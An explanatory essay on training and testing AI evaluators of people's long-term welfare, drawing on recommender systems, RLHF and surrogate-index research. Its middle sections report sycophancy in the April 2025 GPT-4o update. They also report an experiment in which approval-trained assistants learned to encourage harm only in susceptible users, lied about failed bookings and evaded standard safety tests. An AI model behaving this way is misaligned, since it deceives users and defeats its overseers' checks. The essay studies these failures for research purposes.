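| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, each visit would leave Marta worse off by 4, so she stops opening the feed. If a platform gradually raised p, she would use it more and more, then suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only p, the value that produces the longest visits always leaves the user with no benefit. Predicting the length of Marta's visits more accurately would only help the platform find that value sooner.

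Longer visits can also be good for her. If the platform finds posts that hold her interest for longer, so that q is 0.9 and p is 0, she views ten posts on average, as in the row where she gains nothing, but now she gains 10. A platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell the two cases apart.

A higher p isn't always bad either, since posts that are hard to resist may also be more enjoyable. Suppose that as p rises to 0.5, the value of each post rises to 2.4. Marta then views six posts and gains 6, up from five posts and a gain of 5. If value keeps rising with p at the same rate, her benefit peaks at p = 0.5. Beyond that, her visits keep getting longer and her benefit falls, reaching zero when she views about 14 posts.

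The model shows that this pattern is possible, but not that it is common. It also assumes that the reflective side is right, which no record of her clicks could confirm. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments consistent with that assumption, in which researchers got people to stop using social media and some of them seemed happier.

### Asking instead of counting clicks

Many platforms get more information by asking people about what they have just seen. Cunningham and colleagues report on a workshop with people from seven platforms, five of which already used surveys about individual posts or videos. These platforms survey a small random sample of users and train a model to predict everyone else's answers. One platform said these predictions typically correlate at about 0.2 with the real answers, which is as weak as the correlation for the digital twins' predictions.

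Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on viewers' ratings, from 1 to 5, of how well a video matched their interests. The model was right about whether a video was a good match 71.5% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the company's earlier rule. In a test on more than ten million users, adding the model's predictions to the ranking raised the number of high ratings by 5.4%, cut low ratings by 6.8% and raised total engagement by 5.2%. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that satisfaction and engagement needn't conflict.

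*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports similar gains in satisfaction and watch time on a short-video platform, and presents them as a sign of "sustained user value". The test lasted seven days, which is too short to show that the value was sustained. A question about one video also doesn't measure whether the user was glad to spend the evening watching. Marta could truthfully say that each of 40 videos matched her interests and still wish she had called her father instead.

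A short test can favour a ranking that does worse later, even by the company's own measure of success. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook removed some of its quality rules for a random group of users, who were more active than other users after one month but less active after two years.

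Researchers have rarely found that a change in ranking affects well-being. Cunningham and colleagues say that such changes typically move broad measures like well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A simple two-group study would need about 6,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, and about 157,000 per group to detect one of 0.01. Almost no one but the largest platforms could run such a study.

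Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran an unusually large independent test. For six months they changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X, using five rankings that either favoured posts with qualities such as compassion or reasoning, or added credible news. One ranking used a language model to predict which political posts both average Democrats and average Republicans would find valuable. Together, the rankings reduced hostility between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. They had no detectable effect on well-being, and users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

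The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people may have seen their usual feeds on their phones. Feeds may also matter little to how well most people's lives go. But an average can hide a large effect on a few people. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an average change of 1% may come from a 10% change for a tenth of users.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

Chat assistants affect people more directly, because they give advice. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning its answers were geared towards pleasing users at the expense of honesty or good judgement. It confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

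*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

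The update did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it before the release seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The ratings accurately reflected that people liked the answers, but they were a poor guide to whether the assistant was good for people. In this case, a few testers' vague unease was a better guide. This is only a small point in favour of human judgement, because the testers hadn't named sycophancy as the problem, and nobody knows how often similar unease about other updates turned out to be groundless. OpenAI also published no measurements of how much each change contributed. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the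 withdrawal, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Do raters reward agreement?

Developers train assistants on users' thumbs-up ratings and on comparisons by paid raters and volunteers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that people are more likely to prefer responses that match a user's views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how training can turn such a bias into a much stronger tendency in the assistant.

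Suppose a model originally endorses a user's false belief in 20% of its answers. Raters who compare an answer that agrees with one that corrects the user choose the agreeing one 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a difference in score of

ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2

If the answers are otherwise equally good, training to the optimum with a KL penalty of weight λ multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.2/λ). With λ = 0.1, the odds rise about sevenfold, and the model endorses the false belief 65% of the time. With λ = 0.05, it does so 93% of the time. Even though the reward model in this example has learned the raters' preferences perfectly, training exaggerates them because it optimizes for high scores.

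Shapira and colleagues prove that training initially increases agreement whenever agreeing answers score higher on average than the others. They find that agreeing answers do score higher on average in many of the cases they tested. They also work out the smallest penalty on agreement that stops it from increasing.

Penalizing all agreement would be a mistake, because users are often right. To account for this, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge three sets of human comparisons on both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and in votes from the website Chatbot Arena, people chose the answer that agreed more with the user about 59% of the time, leaving out ties. In Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries, they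 did so 52% of the time.

Raters often preferred agreement most strongly when the user was right, which weakens the simple explanation that raters like flattery. When the user made a moral claim that the grader considered invalid, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The voters were choosing answers for themselves, and the annotators were taking part in a project about diverse values, so what a reward model learns depends partly on whom developers ask and how they ask.

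Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured a larger effect when the model had more information about the user. Across 14 models, putting a matching user profile just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. An evaluator built for one person, such as Marta's, needs facts about her to predict how she differs from most people, but a language model given those facts may also become more likely to tell her what she wants to hear.

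### The susceptible two per cent

An assistant could also learn which users to flatter. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. In one experiment, the users asked for support with problems such as the temptation to do something harmful. Only 2% of them approved when the assistant encouraged the harmful behavior. After training, the assistant encouraged it in those users and gave the others appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart by details of their background, even when those details didn't include gullibility.

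Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. Reviewing a small random sample of conversations could easily miss the problem too. If an assistant harms every user in a 2% minority and nobody else, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none of the harmful ones.

Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training didn't help much, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. It did raise the model's scores on the standard tests, which made the model look safer than it was. Having another language model reject harmful examples often worked better. But in a task where the assistant had learned to lie about failed bookings, this filter led it to talk users out of booking instead.

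Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, designed to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how many real users would respond like this or whether any deployed assistant has learned to find them. It does show that training on approval can produce this behaviour without anyone intending it. Wen and colleagues found that real people accepted more wrong answers from a model after it was trained, which makes the general mechanism more believable.

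### Approval now and benefit later

Research on how people use assistants also shows a gap between approval and benefit. Anderson and colleagues cite studies in which models endorsed questionable accounts of personal situations far more often than people did. In other research they cite, users readily took personal advice from assistants but were no better off for it, and sycophantic models left people more dependent on the assistant and less inclined to help others. Current assistants may well be worse judges than a friend who is willing to disagree.

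But nobody trained these systems to predict how people's lives would go. Twitter's algorithm optimized for replies and viewing time, and the new signal in GPT-4o's training was a rating of one answer, so these failures are weak evidence about an evaluator trained on long-term welfare. The successes with surveys don't show that such an evaluator would work, because Meta asked viewers about a video they had just seen.

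Training on later outcomes would be difficult for a more practical reason, which Anderson and colleagues describe as the problem of credit assignment, or working out which of many earlier actions deserve credit for a result. Suppose Marta talks to an assistant 300 times in a year and then rates her life at 7 out of 10. The developers would have to judge 300 conversations from one number, which would also reflect events such as her promotion and her father's illness.

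## What a reliable evaluator would need, and how to test one

A developer can learn very little about 300 conversations from one rating at the end of a year, and that rating comes too late to help Marta. Waiting five years for a better measure of how her life went would make the delay worse. To train an evaluator on lived outcomes, the developer therefore needs to estimate long-term effects from early measurements.

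### Predicting year five from month three

Economists do this with a *surrogate index*, which combines several early measurements into one prediction of a late outcome. Suppose Marta's firm chooses at random which willing employees to transfer. Three months later, the transferred employees rate their jobs 1 point higher than those who stayed, but spend two fewer evenings a month with friends. Older records follow other people for five years. In those records, an extra point of job satisfaction goes with 0.3 points more life satisfaction in year five, and an extra evening a month with 0.25 points more. The estimated long-term effect of a transfer is

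0.3 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = −0.2

After three months, the firm has learned that transfers probably make people slightly less satisfied, if three assumptions hold. The two groups of employees must be comparable, which the random choice ensures. The early measurements must capture the whole effect (the *surrogacy* assumption), so that once you know an employee's job satisfaction and evenings with friends, knowing whether she moved doesn't help you predict year five. And early and late outcomes must be related in the same way in the old records as at the firm.

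Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, prove that the method gives the right average effect under these assumptions, but that the two datasets alone can't show whether the assumptions hold. If the early measurements miss part of the effect, and the late outcome has no upper or lower limit, the data are consistent with any long-term effect.

They tested the method on a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. A nine-year randomised trial in Riverside County had found that the programme raised average employment over the period by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside the later Riverside results and used data on 13,725 people in three other counties to learn how early employment, earnings and benefits relate to later employment. With a year and a half of Riverside data, an index built from those relationships estimated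 a gain of 6.1 points, while assuming that the early effect would last gave 11.7. The index's estimate depended heavily on the length of the early period, and was only 1.1 points with the first three months of data.

This result is encouraging, but early and later employment are the same kind of outcome. Three months of good moods may be a much poorer guide to whether Marta will be glad she moved.

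### Where early measures mislead

Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who uses clicks to predict purchases. This works when adverts are informative, because people who click are often interested in the product, but it fails with clickbait, which people click without buying anything. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website would probably reduce the error, since clickbait is less likely to increase both clicks and time on the site.

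Unmeasured confounders can also make old records misleading. Suppose sociable people see their friends more often and are also more satisfied for other reasons, so that an extra evening really adds only 0.1 points and not 0.25. The firm's estimate then becomes

0.3 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.1

and the transfer looks good instead of bad. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how this kind of confounding can produce a *surrogate paradox*, in which a change raises users' short-term engagement and lowers the share who stay in the long run.

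Online platforms have more experience than anyone with predicting long-term effects from short-term measurements. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Participants thought effects rarely change sign over time. In 200 Netflix experiments, a decision made after two weeks would have matched one made after two months 95% of the time. The best predictor of a long-term measure was often the short-term version of the same measure.

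The exceptions are a problem for a utility evaluator because they include changes to content quality. When Facebook began sending users only the notifications most relevant to them, users spent less time on the site at first and more after a year. The platforms were also predicting business results such as retention, and two months is short compared with a career.

One participant described how a surrogate can fail once somebody optimises it. In past experiments, people who were active on day 7 may also have tended to be active on day 60. A team that wants good day-7 results can send everyone a notification every seven days, which raises activity on day 7 and breaks its link with activity on day 60. A planner that searches for futures in which Marta has a good third month could similarly break the link between that month and whatever comes after it.

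The participants preferred to learn surrogates from experiments, because they expected confounding in ordinary records. In a 21-month advertising experiment on the music service Pandora, methods that relied on such records often gave biased estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign. But few companies have enough long experiments to learn from, and companies usually stop experiments that go badly, which leaves little evidence about what happens when someone persists with a bad change. Career records probably have the same gap, since people tend to leave jobs that make them miserable.

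Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, although even a few such experiments can show whether a surrogate works. Developers of an evaluator can therefore train it mostly on early measurements, but they have to follow some people for years to check those measurements.

### Scores with margins of error

An evaluator that learned from a few long experiments will judge some kinds of future much more reliably than others. Ordinary reward models don't show which, because they output a single score with no principled measure of uncertainty, as *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out.

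Suppose the evaluator did provide one. In the original toy case, Marta's promotion scored 1.8 and her present job 0.8. Say that the evaluator's typical error is 1.5 for life in a new city and 0.2 for the job she already has. A cautious planner ranks futures by

cautious score = estimate − k × typical error

which is the lower of the two confidence bounds that *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that report uncertainty, uses. With k = 1, the promotion gets 0.3 and the present job 0.6, so the planner keeps Marta where she is. It would choose the promotion for any k below about 0.77. The right value of k depends on how bad a mistake would be, which Marta may judge differently from her firm.

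Hahami and colleagues derive a related rule from the whole distribution of possible scores:

cautious score = −c × ln(average of e^(−score/c))

When c is very large, the formula gives the average score, and as c gets close to zero, it approaches the lowest score. Three evaluators scored the strange year at 6.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and the ordinary year at 1.5, 1.3 and 1.2. With c = 10, the strange year still scores higher, at 1.41 to 1.33. With c = 1, it scores lower, at −0.10 to 1.33. The familiar ways of combining an ensemble's scores, such as taking the average or the worst score, are limits or approximations of this formula.

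In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested a way to estimate uncertainty that needs little computation. They trained a small network to reproduce part of a reward model's internal activity on typical answers to school mathematics questions. The small network reproduces that activity badly on unusual answers, and the size of its error becomes the penalty. A language model then wrote 512 answers to each question, and they checked how often the selected answer was correct.

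| Questions | Highest score | Score minus penalty | Lowest penalty, ignoring the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Other reasoning tasks | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped in every row, but the last column shows that most of the benefit came from choosing typical answers. On the two unfamiliar kinds of question, the planner would have done better to ignore the reward model completely. On the other reasoning tasks, heavy search still reduced the cautious score's accuracy, which had peaked at 18.5% with fewer answers to choose from.

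An evaluator can also be right about an unfamiliar future, and Marta's best future may be an unusual one. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) proves a guarantee for cautious selection when different people give different feedback, but the guarantee depends on how well the data cover the best options. If nobody in the data lived anything like Marta's best year, the guarantee is weak in her case.

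An evaluator can also be confident and wrong, because copies trained on similar data share their errors. Five copies of the evaluator trained on people who spend up to five hours a week with friends might differ by only a point or two when rating an 80-hour week, yet all overrate it by about 150 points. Sigerson and colleagues report the same problem on platforms, where surrogate indices give narrow confidence intervals that don't account for biases nobody has thought of.

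### When to ask the person

The planner could ask Marta instead of choosing the present job. A simple rule is to ask whenever the ranges of the two best futures overlap. The promotion's range is 0.3 to 3.3 and the present job's is 0.6 to 1.0. These overlap, so the planner would ask her.

This only helps if she is likely to be right when the evaluator is unsure. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, studied the opposite arrangement, in which a person decides and an algorithm advises. They asked 1,096 online workers to estimate the risk that defendants released before trial would break the terms of their release. A second program used the details of each case and both estimates, the worker's and the algorithm's, and showed the worker the algorithm's estimate only when it seemed likely to help.

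| Arrangement | Score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Worker alone | 0.719 |
| Worker always sees the algorithm's estimate | 0.770 |
| Worker sees it when the program expects it to help | 0.781 |
| Algorithm alone | About 0.80 |
| Worker sees it exactly when it is more accurate | 0.825 |

The last row shows that people and algorithms can do better together than either alone, if something reliably picks the better judge in each case. The program picked correctly 74% of the time. That wasn't enough for the combination to beat the algorithm on this score, although it did slightly better on a score that doesn't square the errors. Workers accepted the algorithm's advice 74% of the time when it appeared selectively and 31% of the time when it always appeared, so people may learn to ignore constant advice.

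Selective advice also changed which mistakes people made. They wrongly predicted that 23% of the defendants who kept the terms would break them, compared with 38% under constant advice, but they missed 51% of those who did break them, compared with 42%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

Noti and Chen could train their program because they knew what each defendant later did. A rule for when to defer to Marta needs similar records, from cases where people and the evaluator disagreed and somebody found out who was right.

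### Helping people judge

When nobody can wait for the outcome, developers depend on human judgements, which they can try to improve. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposed doing this in stages. People train a simple assistant on tasks they can judge, then use it to help them judge a more capable one, and so on. One assistant might check a simulated year for contradictions, and another might find the three days that matter most.

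The proposal assumes that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Judging a backflip seems easier than doing one. Leike and colleagues note that the assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer may be as hard as finding it, but that asking for an explanation as well makes judging easier again. "Is this future better for Marta than that one?" is a yes-or-no question, so an evaluator would have to give reasons that people can check.

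Debate is one way to check those reasons. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this on questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were real. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one.

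Other results are less encouraging. In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that judges did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, but that the results were mixed when everyone had the same information. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues modelled what happens when a weaker system supervises one 400 points stronger on a scale like chess ratings. They estimated that supervision would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate game, but only 9 to 14% of the time in games about social deception, war strategy and hidden flaws in computer code.

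Debate about Marta's future would probably help with the facts. If her father says on the phone that he is fine and the simulation contains his hospital records, one debater can quote them. But no quotation settles whether a year of career success makes up for missing his last months. Debaters can also help by raising considerations Marta has forgotten, but the judge still has to weigh them.

A different approach accepts that the labels are poor and hopes that a strong model will learn something better from them. To test *weak-to-strong training*, researchers train a weak model on correct answers, let it label new examples, and train a strong model on those labels. They then measure

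share of the gap recovered = (strong model on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model on correct labels − weak model)

Suppose a weak model scores 60%, and a strong model scores 70% when trained on the weak model's labels and 80% when trained on correct answers. Training on the weak model's labels has then recovered half the gap between 60% and 80%.

Training a strong model on a weak judge's labels can work where the judge's errors are random, but the model will still learn the systematic ones. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On ordinary language tasks, their best method brought GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5. The task they tried that is closest to a utility evaluator's was predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer. On that task, the usual training recovered only about a tenth of the gap between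 the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels.

People's mistakes about their own futures seem largely systematic, so a strong model trained on their labels could learn to reproduce those mistakes, which is the "human simulator" problem described in research on eliciting latent knowledge.

### One scale for everybody?

Better labels don't remove disagreement between people who are each right about what they want. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that pooling their answers produces an evaluator for an average user who may not exist. If 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want careful qualifications, a pooled model learns to be direct, and the 40% get a worse assistant every time. Someone in the minority on several such questions may find the assistant nearly useless. Gârbacea cites improvements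 of 15 to 30% from personalisation on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks.

The main practical difficulty is that each person supplies few answers. A developer can compromise by starting from the pooled estimate and moving towards Marta's own answers as they accumulate. If people's true scores for a kind of future vary with variance v, and a single answer has an error variance of s, then after n answers her own average should get a weight of

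v / (v + s/n)

With v = 1 and s = 4, her first answer gets a weight of 20%, four answers together get 50%, and 16 get 80%. The evaluator can soon rely almost entirely on her own answers for choices she makes every week, but for a choice she faces once, it has to rely on other people's answers or on what it can infer from her smaller choices.

Gârbacea acknowledges that personalisation can also trap people in their present views and make them easier to manipulate, and proposes personalising within limits that are the same for everyone. This seems workable for chatbots, which can give every user a different answer, but it doesn't solve the problem for futures that people share. If Marta moves, her father lives in that future too, however his own evaluator rates it.

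Suppose three perfectly accurate personal evaluators give these scores:

| Future | Marta | Her father | Her sister | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.2 |
| Year of leave | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.4 |

A planner that maximises the average picks the promotion, and one that protects whoever does worst picks the leave. Many people would say that Marta's own score should count for more, since it is her career. Gârbacea draws on Arrow's theorem, which shows that no way of combining people's rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. She admits that the theorem doesn't apply directly to reward models, which combine scores rather than rankings, but it is hard to dispute her conclusion that every method of pooling involves a choice about values. Making the scores more accurate wouldn't settle which method to use.

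### Futures that change who is judging

The same problem arises for a single person when the chosen future changes what she wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this by giving a person a separate utility function for each state of mind she could be in and letting the AI's actions move her from one state to another.

In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and scores the first exposure at −100. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores every later one at +100. If the AI adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the total is positive from the third exposure onwards, even though the evaluator has measured his approval correctly at every step.

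Using Bob's original preferences would avoid this, but it fails in another case. Derek longs to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves his original wish would encourage him to become one, and would keep encouraging him even after he did and hated it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find a weakness in each.

| Whose judgement counts | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards the AI for making her easier to please |
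| The person at the end | Permits any influence that she ends up approving of |
| The person at the start | Can lock in her first views or make her later self miserable |
| The person she would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping her to change for the better |
| The person at each moment, if the AI leaves her development alone | May allow the AI to do almost nothing |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Misses long-term costs and can still reward influence |
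| One version of her that somebody has picked | Somebody has to pick it |
| Every version she could become | Often allows only inaction |

The last rule is the most careful. It lets the AI act only if every possible version of the person would find the result at least as good as having no AI. In the earlier example, one version of Marta would come to rate the promotion 8 and the year with her father 5, and another would rate them 4 and 8. If both would rate staying in her present job 6, the rule forbids recommending the promotion, because the second version rates it 4, and the year of leave, because the first rates it 5. Marta then stays in her present job, even though neither version thinks it the best option.

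Carroll and colleagues also show that the scores alone don't determine which rule is right. Someone who dreads therapy and is later grateful for it could have the same scores as Bob, but in that case the influence can seem welcome. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, since people often help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of which self counts. Developers could follow that example by telling Marta, before she chooses a future, that it is likely to change what she wants, and how.

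### A staged test

No single experiment can check all of these requirements. The following four-stage test is a proposal that puts together methods from the studies above.

Before collecting data, the developers should publish what the evaluator estimates, which rivals it has to beat and what result would count as failure. The target might be life satisfaction a year after a decision, averaged over five evening calls. The rivals should include the person making the decision, a close friend and a simple rule that predicts the average outcome for everybody. The developers should also repeat some of the calls to estimate the noise ceiling.

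Testing an evaluator requires a large sample. A study needs about 2,050 independent judgements per group to distinguish an accuracy of 72% from one of 68%, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the evaluator and the friend judge the same pairs of futures, and exactly one of them is right on 20% of the pairs, about 980 pairs are enough. Judgements about the same person aren't independent, though. With 20 judgements per person, and a correlation of 0.1 between results for the same person, each group needs about 5,950 judgements instead of 2,050, from roughly 300 people.

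One way to test an evaluator is to have it predict how real choices will turn out, then follow up the people who made them. Each person lives only one future, so the best choices to study are those partly decided by chance, such as entering a lottery for places on a training course or for transfers to another city. Before the draw, the evaluator, each applicant and a friend predict how satisfied the applicant will be if they win and if they lose. The most informative applicants are those who want to win although the evaluator predicts that winning will make them less satisfied. If the winners in this group end up less satisfied than the losers, the evaluator predicted the effect of winning better than the applicants did.

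Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations takes about 175 winners and 175 losers. If the evaluator disagrees with one applicant in ten, the study needs about 3,500 applicants. The researchers should call the applicants again after three and five years, because the platforms' experience suggests that a few effects will reverse. They should also ask whether people are glad about how things turned out, since someone can be satisfied with a life she wouldn't have endorsed.

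The developers should test the evaluator on kinds of experience left out of its training entirely, such as every move abroad or everyone who gave up work to care for a parent. Randomly held-out cases aren't enough because they resemble the training cases. The developers could also train it only on records from before 2020 and test it on lives during the pandemic lockdowns, which were new to nearly everyone. In these tests, the evaluator's margins of error matter as much as its accuracy. If its margins are meant to contain two-thirds of outcomes, about two-thirds should fall within them, in unfamiliar cases as well as familiar ones. The researchers should report the largest errors separately, because a planner may search for them.

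*An independent team should attack the evaluator.* The team gets the evaluator, the world model and plenty of computing power, and is rewarded for finding bad futures that score highly. It reports how good the top-scoring future really is after searching 10, 1,000 and 100,000 futures. People who took no part in the search judge the results, with time to read and a debater on each side. After each repair to the evaluator, the team attacks again, as researchers did with the Go program KataGo. The team should also look for futures that people overrate, because otherwise nobody will know whether the evaluator is easier to fool than people are.

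If the judges examine 300 top-scoring futures and find no bad ones, the true rate of bad ones could still be as high as 1%. It could be higher under a kind of search the team didn't try.

An evaluator could pass the first two stages and still fail badly in a planner. Developers might be tempted to use it after those stages because most people would see them as the real test. An evaluator that fails only under heavy search might still be useful for comparing a few futures that Marta has thought of herself, or in a planner that searches gently, such as a quantiliser.

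### Futures nobody has lived through

Every stage relies on somebody finding out what a future was like. A lockdown was new to the evaluator in the third stage, but people lived through it and reported how they felt. Nobody can yet report on living for 200 years, or in a society where no one needs to work. People can give opinions about descriptions of such lives, and debate can improve those opinions, but researchers have no later reports to compare them with. The judges in the fourth stage also lack such reports for any strange future that the attacking team finds.

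Testing can slowly narrow this gap. A planner could propose only futures that differ a little from lives people have already led, let some volunteers try them, and train the evaluator on what they say before going further. This would keep the evaluator close to the evidence, but each step would take years. It would also miss any harm that takes longer than a step to appear, and it wouldn't work for changes that people can't try on a small scale or undo.
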